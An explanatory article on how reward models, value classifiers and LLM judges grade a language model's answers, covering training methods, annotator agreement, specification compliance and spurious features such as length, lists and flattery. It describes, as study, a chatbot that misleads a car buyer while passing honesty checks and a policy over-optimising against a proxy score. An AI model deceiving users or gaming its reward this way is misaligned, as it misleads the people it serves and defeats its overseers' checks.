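# Can reward models and value discriminators judge whether a language model complies with values, and what do their biases teach it?

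## What are reward models and value discriminators, and what are they asked to judge?

Reward models and value discriminators are programs that grade a language model's answers, and developers use the grades to train that model. A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After training on a large body of text, it can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, and training on prediction by itself does not favour honest answers over evasive ones. Honesty, tact and fairness are also hard to write down as rules a computer could check. So developers collect judgements of answers from people or other AI systems, train a program to reproduce those judgements, and reward the language model for answers that the program scores highly. When the judgements come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning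 from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) takes the standard recipe for RLHF from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI released in 2022.

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A base model is the pretrained or instruction-tuned model that developers turn into a policy or a reward model. A verifier is any model or program whose output serves as the reward.

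### One turn of the training loop

In an invented example, a used-car dealer wants a chatbot that answers buyers honestly. The prompt contains a car's service record, which shows a repair after a front-end collision, and a buyer's question about whether the car was ever in an accident.

The policy first generates several answers to the prompt, which differ because the model draws each token at random from its own probabilities. Suppose there are four: one describes the collision, one mentions "some bodywork", one changes the subject, and one denies everything. The verifier takes the prompt with each answer and returns a number, say 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.5. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that, after such a prompt, the tokens of the two answers above the average become more probable and the tokens of the two below it become less probable. The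 adjustment is larger the further an answer's score is from the average. The process then repeats with the next prompt. According to Lambert, such a run lasts thousands or even millions of batches.

Training usually also uses a frozen copy of the starting policy to compute the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. Developers include this penalty because the verifier's score is only a proxy for what they want. Training too long against a proxy leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better.

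Nobody in this loop needs to read the answers, and the policy receives only the score from the verifier. If the verifier had given 0.9 to the answer that smoothly changed the subject, the same arithmetic would have made such answers more common.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, works much like the example. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the difference by the spread of the scores. The developer therefore doesn't need a second large model to estimate what score to expect.

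Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or a sampling loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes the training objective as a simple cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to the right choice. The policy's probabilities, measured against those of the starting model, act as an implicit reward model, so a bias in the comparisons can still reach the policy even though there is no separate reward model to inspect.

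### Three kinds of verifier

A reward model is a model that developers train on comparisons of answers so that it gives each answer a numerical score. They usually start from a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. The training data are pairs: one prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the annotator chose. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests, which assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

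P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators would pick A in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. A gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, this loss is 0.31 and training changes the scores only slightly, but if the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training raises B's score and lowers A's by considerably more.

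Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, so the scale has no zero point and no pass mark. A reward model can therefore rank one of four answers highest even though all four violate the standard. The formula also has no term for the annotator's reason. An annotator who picks A because it is honest leaves the same record as one who picks it because it is longer and better laid out, and the reward model is trained to fit both.

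*RightDiff* (2026), which compares several families of verifier, describes LLM judges as off-the-shelf language models that compare two answers without task-specific training. The developer writes a prompt, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria), and reads the verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known example from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt tells the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then name the better answer or declare a tie. It also tells the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, though whether a model does so has to be tested.

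Practitioners often run judges at a sampling temperature of zero, which makes the model pick its most probable token each time, so that verdicts vary less from run to run. This addresses random error, meaning wrong verdicts that do not depend on any feature of the question or answer, but not verifier bias, which is systematic error that depends on a feature such as length, topic, dialect or viewpoint. For example, a judge that overrates long answers will still overrate them, and will do so more consistently.

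A value discriminator is a classifier that labels whether a text complies with a stated value or standard. It is trained on single labeled answers, whereas a reward model needs pairs. Its output therefore has a pass mark, which a Bradley-Terry score lacks, so it can reject all four of the dealer's answers.

Researchers more often sort verifiers by how they produce their output. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) separates discriminative models, which output a number through an added layer, from generative models, which use the model's ability to write text, and from implicit models, such as those trained with DPO. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also distinguishes discriminative from generative models, and warns that turning a text predictor into a scorer can distort what the model learned in pretraining. These categories do not match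 the division into reward models, value discriminators and LLM judges. For example, a generative verifier may write out its reasoning as a judge does, while its verdicts still come from training on labelled answers.

### A value discriminator in detail

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the technical report on a model of the same name that handles text and images, describes a verifier of this mixed type called the Value Verifier. It classifies answers in Chinese or English as "good" or "bad".

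The lab first had specialists from the humanities and social sciences draw up a two-level taxonomy of situations in which values matter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote stories of value conflict to fit the taxonomy. The lab turned these stories into questions, some with pictures from image generators or a Google search. For each question with an image, the lab produced several versions of an answer. It added jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into misbehaving) to some of the text questions and threw out cases that the models under study already answered correctly. A final filter, partly automatic and partly human, kept about 80,000 of 140,000 candidates, covering more than 70 kinds of situation.

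The lab used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-72B to reason before giving a verdict. The resulting verifier can write out its full reasoning, for people who want to examine a verdict, or skip the reasoning and return the probability of the token "good" as a continuous score. The two modes are almost equally accurate on the lab's own mix of tests, at 88.1% and 88.2%. During the training of SafeWork-R1, the lab's verifiers supply the rewards for safety and value questions, and fixed rules supply them for general questions.

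Three features of this design deserve some caution. The labels are binary, so a score of 0.6 means that the verifier puts 60% of its probability on "good", not that the answer is 60% compliant. A mildly misleading answer and a merely unusual one could both get that score. The written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, since *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) cites recent studies in which correct verdicts came with unreliable rationales. SafeWork-R1 was also built from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so the verifier and the policy share a base model and could plausibly share its blind spots.

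### What "complies with a value" can mean

Suppose the dealer's chatbot answers the buyer: "Honesty matters more to us than any sale, so here is the full picture. The car passed its inspection in March, and the last owner never had a breakdown." Both claims about the car may be true, but the answer leaves the buyer believing that the car was never in an accident.

In the thinnest sense, a text complies with a value if it mentions it, so an answer that names honesty in its first word complies with honesty. Researchers use word-based measures because they take little effort and can cover many texts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses two word lists coded by human experts. One covers the "Big Two" of psychology: agency, which concerns achieving individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, which concerns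 forming and keeping relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other follows moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns under authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers have reward models score the listed words as one-word replies to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the 54 prompts ask about the worst thing instead. These are needed because a high score for "freedom" means the opposite when the prompt asks for the worst thing, and the mention of the word alone would not distinguish the two cases.

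That contrast moves the measure from mentioning a value to endorsing it, which is what questionnaires try to capture. The most common vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and placed the replies in Schwartz's ten dimensions, beside those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. They define a model's values as a stable structure of preferences that shows in its subjective judgements across many contexts. Since replies to the same question vary between runs, they treat each model as a spread of replies instead of a single point. The data still show only what a model states when a survey-type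 question calls for a judgement, so the dealer's chatbot would do very well on a questionnaire about honesty even if it acted dishonestly.

It does badly when compliance means acting on the value. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) defines this sense of compliance for robots by their behaviour, regardless of what they profess. Under the strict definition, a robot is exactly aligned with a person if its behaviour is optimal under that person's reward function. A looser version requires only that, from every starting situation, the robot's behaviour earns within ε of the best possible reward under that function.

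Brown and colleagues also treat an alignment test as having two error rates. A false positive is approval of an agent that falls short, and a false negative is rejection of one that meets the standard. The same terms apply to verdicts on single answers. Brown and colleagues warn that exact verification is impossible when the tester can only ask which action the agent would take. Their agents move through grid worlds and a driving simulator, so the result does not transfer directly to chatbots, but a verifier that sees one answer at a time has little advantage over that tester. It may also lack the facts it needs. If the prompt left out the service record, the verifier could not tell from the dealer's two sentences that they were deceptive.

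A written specification can make the standard checkable, but the verdict then depends on the wording. The dealer's answer passes under "make no false statements" but fails under "create no false impressions". Shanghai AI Lab labels an answer "good" only if it aligns with the relevant value and, when the prompt is malicious, also steers the conversation toward a constructive outcome. A bare refusal to help with a fraud would seem to miss that label, yet it would fit the "safe with refusal" category in the lab's separate Safety Verifier.

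The value compliance that matters for training is how well an answer meets a stated value, as judged by competent people applying that value. By that measure, the dealer's chatbot fails, while a blunt "Yes, a front-end collision, and we repaired it" passes even though it doesn't mention honesty.

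## How well do verifiers agree with people about values?

Competent people often read the same text differently when the subject is values, which limits how well any verifier can agree with them. If two annotators give the same label to a share *a* of the texts, a verifier can match at most one of them on the rest, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed (1 + *a*) / 2. For example, if they agree on 60% of the texts, the limit is 80%.

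### How far people agree

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators read 1,000 Russian texts describing situations and chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each. Two annotators labelled each text separately, using definitions of the values, and they chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. By the formula above, no verifier could match more than about 81% of the individual choices. The reference labels, which two language models had jointly chosen, matched 78.1%, close to that limit. Agreement among people, and between people and models, may be lower on other texts, because two models had already agreed on a label for every text in this set.

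Raw percentages also depend on how common each label is. If nearly every answer is "yes", two people who never read the texts will agree nearly always. Researchers therefore report kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The Russian texts gave 0.58. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) contains a more extreme case. Three annotators marked whether each of 698 values, rights and duties was relevant to a given situation. Any two of them agreed 90.3% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.07. Solving the formula backwards puts chance agreement at just under 90%, which would happen if about 94% of all marks fell on the same side. The high percentage is therefore almost no evidence that the annotators could tell relevant values from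 irrelevant ones. (Kappa can also be too harsh in such cases, because a handful of disagreements weighs heavily when one label dominates.)

Grading a whole answer doesn't seem to be easier than naming a value. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students in machine learning scored 100 model answers from 1 (strongly rejects the limitation) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Their scores were identical for 56% of the answers and within one point for 95%, with a kappa of 0.43. GPT-4.1, the LLM judge, matched one student's score on 80% of the answers and the other's on 62%. Its average was 71%, and the highest possible was 78%, because it could match only one student when the two disagreed. The judge agreed with the first student much more often than the students agreed with each other, but these figures don't show which student graded better.

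A judge's score also depends on how many easy cases the test contains. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed in only about 25% of cases. On those unanimous cases, an LLM judge scored 0.93 against the human label when it gave a yes/no verdict, but only 0.63 when it used a graded scale. The judge performed worse as the people agreed less. Asking the judge to explain its verdict did not help in either format.

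### The ValueEval competitions

ValueEval, a pair of public competitions held in 2023 and 2024, was an early test of whether classifiers can find values in text. Crowdworkers supplied the labels for the 2023 competition. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) reports that three people answered 54 yes/no questions about each argument, one per value, for a total of 774,360 answers on 4,780 new arguments. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), the annotators spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds a question, and all of them had a Western background. The organisers then inspected 727 arguments and changed labels where they thought necessary. Some conclusions referred to a value outright, which had confused some crowdworkers.

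In *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, 2023), 39 teams competed to label more than 9,000 arguments using 20 value categories. Systems were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true labels that it finds). The best F1 was 0.87 for nature and more than 0.70 for three other categories. For stimulation, hedonism, face (a person's public image) and humility, no team got above 0.39. Arguments about nature probably share a distinctive vocabulary, while appeals to face or humility are more often implicit.

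One of the entries, *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023), reached an overall F1 of 0.48, against a baseline of 0.42. Its best single component compared each argument with a written description of each value, and outperformed two classifiers that learned the values from labelled arguments alone. This is weak early evidence that definitions help, and newer work on specifications partly supports it.

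The second competition, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), was more demanding. For every sentence of a text, systems had to detect which values it refers to and whether it attains or constrains each of them. A sentence about a cancelled pension refers to security but constrains it. A system that handles only the first task can't distinguish that sentence from one about a generous pension, so it would be of little use as a verifier. The labels also became finer. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) explains that the data use 19 refined values arranged in a circle, where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Confusing two neighbours is presumably a milder mistake than confusing two opposites, but a plain F1 score penalises both equally.

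The classifiers of 2023 were tiny by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what a modern language model can do. The 2023 labels are a more lasting problem, because a system that matched them perfectly would reproduce the snap judgements of a small pool of Western crowdworkers.

### The Value Verifier's scores

Shanghai AI Lab tested its Value Verifier, the "good" or "bad" classifier described earlier, on six public benchmarks and four test sets of its own. Its average accuracy was 88.2% with all ten weighted equally. It averaged 84.6% on the public benchmarks and 93.5% on the lab's own sets.

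Before the lab trained it as a verifier, the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 76.8% on the public benchmarks and 68.7% on the lab's own sets. Training added about 8 points on the public benchmarks and about 25 on the lab's sets, so a fair part of what the verifier learned is probably the lab's own standard and style of question. That is fine for a developer who wants to enforce the lab's standard, but the 88.2% probably overstates how well the verifier would apply anyone else's.

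The verifier's lowest score was 61.4%, on a multiple-choice benchmark that the lab abbreviates as MB, and it scored the same whether or not it reasoned before giving a verdict. Widely used models also did poorly there. GPT-4o scored 60.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54.3%, while the untrained base model scored 54.0%. Either the questions are unusually hard or many competent people would reject the answer key, and accuracy scores can't show which. On FLAMES, where the verifier has to judge open-ended answers, it scored 95.0% and the base model 67.0%. Because the verifier's scores vary this much between benchmarks, their average doesn't predict much about how well it would judge another value.

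### Can a verifier apply a value profile that it is given?

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested whether a verifier can judge by one person's values when the prompt states them. They used the answers of about 94,000 respondents to the World Values Survey to choose 18 combinations of values along two axes, traditional versus secular-rational and survival versus self-expression. They paired each combination with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as concise or verbose, to make 288 simulated users. For each of 24 questions taken from real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4o wrote two answers that leaned opposite ways on a survey statement without quoting it, then rewrote them in different styles. In each of 165,888 comparisons, the verifier sees a user's profile and two answers and has to pick the one that user would prefer.

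The test covered four LLM judges and two trained reward models. The best accuracy was about 42% without a profile and about 75% with the full profile, which contained roughly 200 statements about values and four about style. Accuracy rose above 99% when the prompt contained only the relevant statements.

The study's design nearly guarantees the 99%, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly from the relevant facts alone. The figure therefore doesn't prove that verifiers can judge values almost perfectly once they have the right facts. The gap of about 25 points still measures how badly a verifier does at finding the one or two statements that matter among 200. A judge needs the same skill when a developer gives it a long list of principles.

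Reasoning before the verdict narrowed the gap a little for some judges, by 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1-Mini when the prompt included values, and by 2 to 4 for Qwen-2.5-7B. It did not help Llama-3.1-8B or Gemini-2.5-Flash, though the researchers had capped Gemini's reasoning. In one case, the simulated user didn't consider God important but wanted traditional norms for children. GPT-4.1-Mini picked the faith-affirming answer when it replied at once, and the secular one when it first wrote out what the user's profile implied. All six verifiers also tended to follow the user's style preferences over the user's values when the two conflicted, and they leaned toward secular answers when they had no profile.

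No real person chose between the benchmark's answers, a weakness that more capable models won't fix. Ghate and colleagues infer the "correct" choice from a survey response, and acknowledge that the "misaligned" answer is sometimes only the more neutral of the two. Human checkers found 98.6% of the sampled data valid, which supports the claim that the answers express the intended values. This doesn't show that someone who holds a value would prefer the answer that expresses it, and people are often inconsistent about this.

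If the trouble is finding the relevant facts, one remedy is to select them beforehand. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) have a language model rate the relevance of each of 19 Schwartz values to a query as 0, 0.5 or 1. They multiply each rating by how much the user cares about that value relative to the user's own average, and put only the top two values into the prompt. Suppose a user's relative scores are 1.2 for security and 0.8 for achievement, and a query about a promotion is rated 0.5 for security and 1 for achievement. The products are 0.6 and 0.8, so achievement ranks first even though the user cares more about security. Answers written this way fitted users' profiles better than answers written from the full profile. The experiment tested writing answers, not judging them, so it only indirectly supports the idea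 that the trouble is finding the relevant facts.

### How researchers check an LLM rater

The remedy also depends on another model to judge which values are relevant, and much research on values now relies on such judgments. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to sort answers into those that express a given value and those that don't. They then calculated the difference in the answering model's average internal activity between the two groups, and treated it as the model's representation of the value. They checked the sorting against human annotators, which is important here because any systematic error by GPT-4o-mini would become part of the representation they went on to study.

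For *Labels have Human Values* (2026), ten psychologists reviewed 3,000 cases in which a language model had assigned a Schwartz value, and marked each assignment correct or wrong. This check can find wrongly assigned values but not values the model failed to assign, because the psychologists reviewed only the assignments it made. Only one psychologist judged each case, so their agreement with each other can't be measured.

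Raters agree more when the standard is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an LLM judge decided whether an answer contained a specific violation from a rubric. Over 180 comparisons, the judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and the people agreed with each other to about the same degree. That kappa is clearly higher than the 0.43 for open-ended grading of human-rights answers, although the sample covered only 90 answers.

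An agreement rate can also hide errors that run mostly in one direction. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three annotators and two LLM judges decided whether answers were aligned with a documented cultural norm. One judge, from the Gemma family, agreed with the annotators 85.7% of the time, close to the result in *EUDAIMONIA*. When it called an answer aligned, the annotator agreed in 96.1% of cases. But it called only 48.6% of the answers aligned, while the annotators called 59.0% aligned. With 105 human labels, these percentages imply that the judge rejected 13 of the 62 answers that people had marked as aligned, a false negative rate of about 21%. The second judge, from the Qwen family, was strict in almost the same way, so combining the two judges' votes would hardly have helped.

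Two raters can also differ mainly in how readily they find a value in a text. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini label the morals that people and language models drew from stories. They gave the same yes/no label 85.3% of the time, and their labels put the values in much the same order of frequency. Yet GPT-4o found no Schwartz value in 35.9% of the human-written morals, while Gemini found none in only 4.8%. An estimate of how many people express no recognisable value would therefore be about seven times larger with GPT-4o as the rater than with Gemini.

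Both raters found a value in nearly all morals written by language models (the share without one was 2.6% for GPT-4o and 0.1% for Gemini). The paper suggests that models may signal common values more explicitly than people do. If so, a rater threshold set on human writing will be too lenient for the model answers that a verifier has to grade.

### Compliance with a written specification

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by writing down what it wants, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec. Judging whether an answer complies with the spec seems closer to applying a rule than to detecting a value, but the judge models still disagree a good deal.

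Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. One asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. The researchers gave three judges (Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) the complete Model Spec and answers from five OpenAI models. Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, compared with a little over half if they had flagged answers at random at the same rates. Kappa across all three judges was 0.42.

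This much disagreement can change a study's conclusion. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five OpenAI models break the specification on the same request, which they take as a sign that the specification itself is at fault. Among the requests on which the five models' answers differed most, this happened in 9.7% of cases by majority vote of the judges, but in 49.4% when a flag from any single judge was enough.

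Zhang and colleagues checked cases by hand and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the principles, not from oversight. In one case, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer gives a detailed outline that omits both. o3 passed the answer because it contained no scientific falsehood, while Claude failed it because omitting well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. The used-car dealer's misleading answer raises the same problem. In another case, the judges split over whether an educational example of a loan-approval formula needs a disclaimer about financial advice. In a third, a model declined to retell a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini accepted the refusal as sensible pushback, while Claude rejected it because users may have their own material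 transformed. Claude flagged the most answers overall, but no judge was the strictest in every context, so a developer couldn't correct for the disagreement by adjusting one judge's threshold.

Judges can agree with each other and still miss important differences between answers. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The compliance check passed all of these answers, so using it as a reward would not teach a model to prefer the more helpful refusals.

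Zhang and colleagues designed these requests to create conflict, so they are much harder than ordinary ones. All five models passed on 76.1% of a random sample of the generated requests, but on only 17.9% of those where the models' answers differed strongly. Agreement of about 70% is therefore a poor estimate for everyday traffic, though it may be a reasonable one for contested cases, where a developer most needs a verifier. The study has no human verdicts on compliance, so it can show that the judges differ but not which of them is right.

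*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests a weaker requirement, that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own specification when a model from the same company is the judge. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Averaging over three judges from different companies gave similar totals, which suggests that models don't simply favour themselves. But judges can give similar totals and still disagree about many single answers, as the stress test shows. A model could also pass by misreading the specification in the same way when it answers and when it judges.

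The Model Spec tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm in an emergency, but also to stick to disclaimers and generic advice. When several models responded to an emergency with instructions for CPR, the judges marked them non-compliant. That verdict is defensible under a literal reading, but Ahmed and colleagues see it as a failure of the wording, since CPR would prevent the harm. A rule that refusals should be short and free of preaching was straightforward to evaluate.

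More detailed wording seems to reduce disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave panels of language models a structured definition for each category of content. This cut disagreement between models on real conversations by a factor of up to 57. The models also followed the definitions more closely than human annotators, who tended to use intuition instead of the written rules and to pick one category when several applied. Most of the remaining disagreements arose where more than one provision applied and the text did not specify what to assume about the user's intent.

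This is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from vague texts, which a developer can fix, but weaker evidence that the resulting verdicts are right. In the CPR case, the judges went wrong because they followed the text faithfully, and an annotator who went by intuition would probably have approved the answer. When judges apply a detailed specification literally, the quality of their verdicts depends almost entirely on whether its writers foresaw the case.

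### When violations are rare

The agreement rates so far come mostly from test sets with many violations. Ahmed and colleagues sampled their prompts evenly across preliminary scores to get both compliant and non-compliant answers, and the annotators in *The Culture Within* rejected about 40% of the answers. Violations of a given value may be much rarer in ordinary use. If so, a larger share of a verifier's flags would be wrong, even if its error rates stayed the same.

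Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers violate a value, and a discriminator catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of compliant answers. It flags 18 of the 20 violations and 49 of the 980 compliant answers, so only 27% of the 67 flagged answers are violations. The table shows results for the same discriminator with other numbers of violations.

| Violations per 1,000 answers | Violations caught | Compliant answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy | Kappa |
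|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 94.9% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | about 50 | 8% | 95.0% | 0.14 |

Accuracy rises slightly between the rows. With 20 violations, a program that approved everything would have an accuracy of 98%, higher than the discriminator's. Shanghai AI Lab's safety tests contain a milder real example, in which accuracy alone makes a model look far more usable than it is. On the WildGuard test set, Meta's Llama-4-Scout had an accuracy of 82.2% but an F1 of only 45.1%, while the lab's own Safety Verifier had an accuracy of 94.0% and an F1 of 81.2%.

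In the middle row, only two of the 933 answers that the discriminator approves are violations. That might satisfy a developer who wants to screen out most violations and can accept losing some good answers. The discriminator is less suitable for assigning penalties in training, because most of the answers it penalises are compliant. If training works and violations become rarer, a growing share of the penalties falls on compliant answers, as the last row shows.

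A second check on the flagged answers can help. If another verifier with the same error rates checked the 67 flags, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 violations and only two or three of the 49 mistakes, so around 87% of the confirmed flags would be right. This calculation assumes that the two verifiers make their mistakes independently, which may not hold, since the two judges in *The Culture Within* were both too strict. A person may be a better second check than another language model.

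### Does matching the consensus show that a rater is right?

Researchers who rely on LLM raters respond to the evidence of human disagreement by arguing that people are noisy, and that a good rater may track what people think on average better than any single annotator does. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite earlier validations of this, and the finding looks solid. *Whose Values?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the social media posts whose values people agreed about most. On other posts, the model's ratings were off from the crowd's average by 0.76 points, compared with 1.11 for an individual person. The model's correlation with a randomly chosen person was 0.294, which was 46% higher than the correlation between two people (which implies about 0.20 for people). *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a measure that penalizes large errors more heavily and found an error of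 1.45 for the model, compared with 1.74 for people.

Some of this advantage comes from averaging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three human coders and found that models generally agreed better with the coders' majority vote than with individual coders. A majority vote across models also agreed better with individual coders than the average single model did. Combining several raters, whether people or models, removes individual quirks, so comparing one person with a crowd's average puts the person at a disadvantage.

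Whether removing quirks is an improvement depends on why people disagreed. Someone who answers 54 questions in under three minutes will make mistakes, and so will an annotator who forgets a rule that the specification states plainly. When disagreements come from such mistakes, averaging cancels them out, so the consensus is a better guide than any one annotator, and a rater that predicts it well deserves some trust.

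When people disagree because they hold different views, a rater can score higher on agreement than people do just by predicting which view is more common. Suppose 60 of 100 competent people think that a certain joke about religion violates a standard of respect, and 40 think that it doesn't. Two people drawn at random give the same verdict 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A rater that always returns the majority's verdict matches a random person 60% of the time and the consensus every time. But the 40 who disagree would consider it wrong about every joke of this kind, so from their point of view its error is systematic. If the annotators had come from a community with the opposite split, the same rater would never have matched the consensus on these jokes.

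The consensus can also be wrong about facts. Annotators who have not seen the service record will mostly approve the dealer's answer about the inspection in March, and a rater that predicts their average rating will approve it too. The rater would agree very closely with the annotators even though the answer deceives the buyer.

Researchers could validate raters better while still using human labels. They could ask the same annotators to label some texts twice, which would help separate slips from settled views because slips tend to change on the second pass. They could also report a rater's accuracy separately for unanimous and divided cases, as *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* does. Where annotators remain divided, a rater could estimate what share of people would call the answer a violation. Developers would then have to decide openly what reward to give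 an answer that 40% of competent people accept, a decision they make without noticing when they use majority labels.

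## What do reward models respond to besides the value?

Comparison data don't record why annotators chose an answer, so any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answers can raise a reward model's score. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers from the used-car dealer's chatbot and pick the honest answer every time. In 90 of the pairs, the honest answer is longer, because describing a repair takes more words than denying it. A reward model that measured only length would agree with the annotators on those 90 pairs. If length is easier to compute than honesty, training may well produce a score that depends mostly on length. The model would then give high scores to long, dishonest answers, and a 90% agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

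### How a correlation becomes a score

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such correlations in the Skywork collection, a public set of comparisons behind many leading open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula, solved for the difference in scores, shows how many points these percentages are worth:

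r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

This gives 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon. A reward model with no other information would add these amounts to every answer that contains a list or jargon, regardless of its content.

Some of that bonus may be deserved, since a list can be clearer than a paragraph. To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers into pairs that differed mainly in length, list structure, jargon, vagueness, or flattery of the user. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). People may notice a feature more easily in such artificial pairs than in ordinary answers, which could exaggerate the gap but wouldn't explain why the reward model's scores went up.

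### SEAL: intended and unintended features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured how strongly a reward model responds to each of many features at once. They used Anthropic's public collection of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4-turbo mark every answer for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, which the developers wanted to reward. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model may pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted a regression:

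score = prompt effect + β₁ × (feature 1 present) + β₂ × (feature 2 present) + … + error

Each β is a feature's imprint, or how many points the score rises when the feature is present and the others stay the same. The prompt effect accounts for what the two answers to a prompt have in common.

Revel and colleagues compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, only one of which had Anthropic's comparisons in its training data. Harmlessness had an imprint of −0.85 in the model trained without the comparisons and 2.09 in the model trained with them, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the comparisons therefore taught the intended value, but the imprint of eloquence was still about 40% as large as that of harmlessness. These figures depend on GPT-4-turbo's labels, and a different model might assign some of them differently.

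The trained model still scored the rejected answer above the chosen one in 26% of the comparisons, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. In 18% of comparisons, both the earlier model and the trained one disagreed with the annotator. In the other 8%, only the trained model did, so training had made those verdicts worse.

The annotators may have been wrong in many of the cases where both reward models disagreed with them. When GPT-4-turbo's labels favoured one answer, they matched the annotator's choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with the annotator, but in only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed. GPT-4-turbo and the reward models may instead share a bias, and the study's results don't show which explanation is right.

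In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4-turbo's labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. This number is less prominent but seems more important for judging values. An annotator still had to choose one of the answers, and the reward model was trained to reproduce that choice. Unless the labels missed a finer difference, the model could learn only tone, polish or noise from such a pair.

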